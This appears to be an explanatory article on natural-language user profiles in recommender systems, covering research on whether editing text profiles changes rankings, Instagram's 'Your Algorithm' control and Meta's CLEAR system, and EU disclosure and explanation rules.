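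## Profiles that users can read

Some recommenders now show users a written description of their tastes, which, unlike an embedding, they can read directly. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed replacing embeddings altogether with text that users can read and edit. Whether such a profile describes what the recommender computes depends on how the profile is connected to the ranking.

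Suppose a shopper's profile reads "owns a dog and has a new baby", and she deletes the part about the baby. The table shows what happens under three designs.

| Design | What the deletion can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| The text is the model's only information about her | Every score | How the trained model responds to text |
| A language model writes the text from her history, while the recommender ranks with an embedding | The text itself | Any recommendation |
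| The platform keeps a list of interests beside its ranking models | The steps that read the list | Her history and her embedding |

If the text profile is the only input, it contains all the information the model has about the user. The model may not use all of it, though. It uses a sentence only if changing that sentence changes the recommendations.

A text written afterwards can describe the shopper accurately but be wrong about how the recommender works. The names that language models give to sparse features have the same weakness, though researchers can change a feature and see how the recommendations change. Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, point out that explanations often mention content such as genre whether or not the recommender relies on it. For three recommenders on MovieLens 1M and Last.FM, they tried to predict how many users would see each item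 in their top ten. An item's popularity and how often similar users had chosen it mattered far more than how many items of the same genre were in its recipients' histories. Genre had an importance of zero in five of the six tests and 0.1 in the other. The tests covered only how many people see an item, so genre may still affect which people see it.

### A text profile as the only input

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built a recommender that knows users only through a paragraph of text. They tested it on Amazon reviews of films and television, and on TripAdvisor hotel reviews. The system first extracts a topic from each review, such as "pool" from "the swimming pool is fantastic". It scales the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and scores each topic by

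|average rating| × share of the user's reviews × min(2, |average rating| / standard error)

Suppose a guest has written 40 hotel reviews. Ten are about pools, with an average rating of 0.6, and two are about breakfast, with an average of −0.9. If the standard error is 0.1 for both, pools score 0.6 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.30 and breakfast scores 0.9 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.09. Pools rank higher because she writes about them more often, although she feels more strongly about breakfast.

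A language model, either Llama 2 or Mistral, then turns reviews on the top five topics into a profile of at most 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2 uses the profile and the title of a film or hotel to predict the user's rating from 1 to 5. Ramos and colleagues trained GPT-2 for this task without user or item identifiers.

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original Llama 2 profiles. Both teams used openly available language models. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predicted ratings, in stars, so lower is better.

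| Model | Films, original | Films, repeated | Hotels, original | Hotels, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 1.505 | 1.505 | 1.277 | 1.277 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| Text profile | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.804 | 0.809 |

The text profile is slightly less accurate than matrix factorisation on both datasets. This result held up in five more training runs on the film data with different random seeds, which gave errors between 0.947 and 0.960.

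The ranking scores are also high, with a repeated NDCG@10 of 0.945 for text profiles on films and 0.948 for matrix factorisation, but ranking the films by popularity alone scores 0.898. The test ranks only films that the user rated in the test data. The average user has about 60 ratings, and a tenth of them are in the test data, so the model usually has to order only about six films, all of which the user chose.

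Mamie and van den Bergh also replaced the profile with other people's reviews of the film, which left the model with no information about the user. NDCG rose from 0.928 with the profile to 0.934 without it, but the rating error also rose, from 1.062 to 1.105. The profile therefore helped the model predict a user's star ratings but not rank her films. The errors here are higher than in the main experiment, even for what appears to be the same profile model, so these results can safely be compared only with each other.

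### Editing a profile without changing the ranking

To find out how the model uses the profile, Mamie and van den Bergh predicted ratings for every combination of 25 profiles and 24 items. Differences between items accounted for 48.3 percent of the variation in predicted ratings, and differences between profiles for 47.6 percent. Only the remaining 4.1 percent depended on which profile was combined with which item. When the model also received item descriptions, this share rose to 16.1 percent.

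A profile therefore mostly raises or lowers all of a user's predicted ratings together, much as in the earlier example, where every film had 0.7 on the "parent" coordinate and parents' scores rose without changing the order of the films. Only the part of a prediction that depends on the combination of user and item can give two users different rankings.

They then edited a profile of a user who liked romantic comedies "with authentic love stories". They changed the preference first to romantic comedies with plenty of action and then to crime and mystery thrillers. For each version, the model rated 330 items, 110 from each of three genres.

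| Genre of item | Rating with romance profile | Change after adding action | Change after switching to crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | +0.186 | +0.059 |
| Action | 4.008 | +0.195 | +0.066 |
| Crime | 3.999 | +0.204 | +0.086 |

Both edits raised the ratings of all three genres by about the same amount. Switching to crime moved crime items up by an average of only 3.9 places out of 330, and none of the differences between genres was statistically significant.

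Perhaps the model failed to detect the new genre in the text. To test this, Mamie and van den Bergh bypassed the text by adding the average difference between crime and romance profiles to the model's internal vectors. A probe's probability of "crime" rose from 6 to 100 percent, but the average rating of crime items fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984, and their average rank moved by at most 0.2 places. The probe's response was partly guaranteed, because the added direction was the one it reads, but the nearly unchanged ranking shows that the model can represent a preference for crime without using it to rank items.

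The internal vectors also reveal little about real users' tastes. A linear probe was 44.9 percent accurate at predicting which of three genres a user had reviewed most, below the base rate of 53.0 percent. The vectors formed clear clusters, but these reflected the wording of the profiles and matched users' main genres no better than chance.

A harder ranking test suggests why. For each of 200 users, several recommenders ranked 100 items, only one of which the user had chosen. The table gives the chosen item's average percentile, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is the top of the list.

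| Recommender | Trained to | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorisation | Rank items | 0.806 |
| Most popular items | – | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorisation | Predict ratings | 0.547 |
| Text profile, titles only | Predict ratings | 0.542 |
| Text profile, titles and descriptions | Predict ratings | 0.510 |

The text-profile model hardly personalises its recommendations. Mamie and van den Bergh blame its training data, which contain only items that users chose and reviewed. The data never pair a horror film with someone who would avoid it, so the model can do well by learning which users give high ratings and which films receive them. Ordinary matrix factorisation has nearly the same problem when it learns to predict ratings, so the use of text probably isn't the cause. Mamie and van den Bergh suggest training the text model to rank chosen items above others, but they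 have not tested this yet.

Ramos and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a different test. They had a language model add a preference for a feature, such as comedy, to 200 profiles that didn't express one. Every feature they tried then made up a larger share of the top ten recommendations. When they changed a liking for a feature into a dislike, its share fell only slightly, probably because most reviews in the training data were positive.

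The two editing tests are hard to compare. Ramos and colleagues edited full profiles and had to lengthen them before the recommendations changed. Mamie and van den Bergh used three single-sentence profiles, which are unlike the paragraphs the model was trained on, so their results may understate how much a user could change the recommendations. Repeating the original editing test on the reproduced model would help settle this.

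Mamie and van den Bergh's experiments support only the claim that editing a profile can change how high the predicted ratings are overall. This is much weaker than their conclusion that users can steer the predictions by editing their profiles.

### Asking for more or less of a topic

Text profiles can work better with a language model that hasn't been trained to predict these users' ratings. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 write a profile from 50 films in a user's history. They added a request such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies" and had the same model score 100 films, half of which had the genre or content warning in the request.

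The measure was the change in AUC, here the probability that a random film with the requested property ranks above a random one without it. For the last column, the film descriptions also stated whether the warning applied.

| Request | Genres | Content warnings | Content warnings, labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | +0.110 | +0.032 | +0.121 |
| Less | −0.065 | −0.017 | −0.172 |

Unlike the edits in the reproduction, these requests moved the right films, but not very far. The effect was weakest for requests that a user might care about most. Asking to avoid films in which a dog dies lowered the AUC by only 0.001. The effects were much larger with labels, which suggests that the model often interpreted the request correctly but lacked the information to identify which films it applied to.

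The result also depends on the ranking method. When Zhou and colleagues ranked films by the similarity between text embeddings of the profile and each film's description, asking for less of a topic raised films on that topic, with an average change of +0.047. The embedding of a profile that says "does not want horror" is probably closer to those of horror films than the embedding of a profile that doesn't mention horror. All these averages come from the same ten users, so the effects could differ for other people.

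### Interest lists on Facebook and Instagram

Platforms listed people's interests long before language models could write profiles. In *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), the Pew Research Center reported that 74 percent of US adults on Facebook didn't know that the site kept a list of their interests and traits for advertisers. After looking at their own lists, 59 percent said the categories described them accurately and 27 percent said they didn't. The survey didn't test whether Facebook used the categories to choose what people saw.

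Instagram introduced a more direct control, "Your Algorithm", on 10 December 2025. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), it began with Reels, the app's short videos, and by June 2026 it covered the whole app. Users see an AI-written summary of their interests and can add topics or ask to see less of one. Some posts carry a label, such as "From Running", naming the interest that led to the recommendation.

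*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind this list at Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests from the user's recent activity. The system turns each proposed phrase into a vector in the recommender's embedding space and searches the user's history for activity that supports it. It then shows a selection of the supported interests.

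When 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests, they called about 88.5 percent of them accurate. These ratings don't measure whether the list faithfully shows what the system inferred. Of the interests that users rejected, 41 percent reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, so in those cases the list may have correctly shown a wrong inference.

The list is also incomplete. Requiring at least three supporting events for each interest raised the share of listed interests that matched a language model's reference profile from 69.9 to 77.4 percent, but lowered the share of the reference profile's interests that appeared in the list from 46.2 to 28.7 percent. In a separate test, the system could link only 54.4 percent of users' past activity to any interest it kept. Guo and colleagues describe the list as "not a claim that the system's entire latent state is visible".

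When a user adds "painting", the system searches for painting videos, raises their scores and can reserve places for them near the top of the feed. On average, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6 percent of the interests they added. In a randomised experiment, Meta removed these steps one after another.

| Step removed | Fall in same-day delivery, in percentage points |
|---|---|
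| Higher scores for matching videos | 8.7 |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 |
| Search for matching videos | 13.7 |
| All steps | 33.5 |

This is strong evidence that adding an interest affects the feed. It also suggests that users would have received a matching video for roughly 46 percent of added interests without any of these steps, though the experiment used a slightly different measure. A matching video therefore doesn't prove that the edit worked. Neither does a "From Running" label if Instagram assigns it by topic, because the ordinary ranking models also recommend running videos.

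The evidence on removing interests is less informative. In another randomised experiment, an additional filter reduced the same-day reappearance of unwanted interests by 11.8 percent compared with the existing filter. That is a relative change, so it doesn't show how often unwanted topics still appear.

Editing a profile doesn't change the ranking models or the user's existing history. If a user removes "new parent", the system can hold back videos it classifies as being about parenting, but her embedding may still encode parenthood and affect which cooking videos she sees. Adding an interest can change the embedding indirectly, because her reactions to the new videos become part of her history. The ranking also involves much more than a list of topics. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes a process that uses several machine learning models whose inputs change often.

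Meta ran these experiments itself, and controlled tests of "Your Algorithm" by outsiders are hard to find. An Engadget reporter who tried the control was surprised by how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, although the system labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding (*Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, 2026). Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, found that users can't use the control to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Without a comparison account, such trials can show what the control accepts but not that an edit changed the feed.

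*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, offers a design for a better test. Its test accounts first show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, and then signal that they no longer want to see it. The audit compares their feeds with those of accounts that showed no such interest. On Instagram, researchers could give pairs of accounts the same history and edit the interest list for only one account in each pair. They would need many pairs, since two identical accounts may receive different videos by chance.

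### What platforms must disclose

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, give reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users are given for changing the parameters. These duties concern the system as a whole, so a platform could plausibly meet them by stating that it uses viewing history, without disclosing anyone's embedding. A named feature such as "new parent" might count as a main parameter if it had a large effect on recommendations in general, but one feature among thousands is unlikely to qualify.

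The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access their personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An embedding stored under someone's account plausibly fits this definition, as does a stored value for "new parent", even if the inference is wrong. This is less clear for a model like SASRec, which can compute an embedding when needed and then discard it. Even a user who received their embedding would learn very little from a hundred unlabelled decimals.

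The GDPR separately requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this duty in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how different data would have changed the result, could be sufficient. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

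By this standard, a fluent profile written afterwards would be a poor explanation if the recommender ranked items by something else. A named feature would be more useful, provided that steering had shown it affected the decision and its name was accurate. But the duty to explain mainly covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing the next cooking video probably doesn't qualify, but deciding who sees a job or loan offer might. It is uncertain how far the duty would cover the embeddings behind such a decision.
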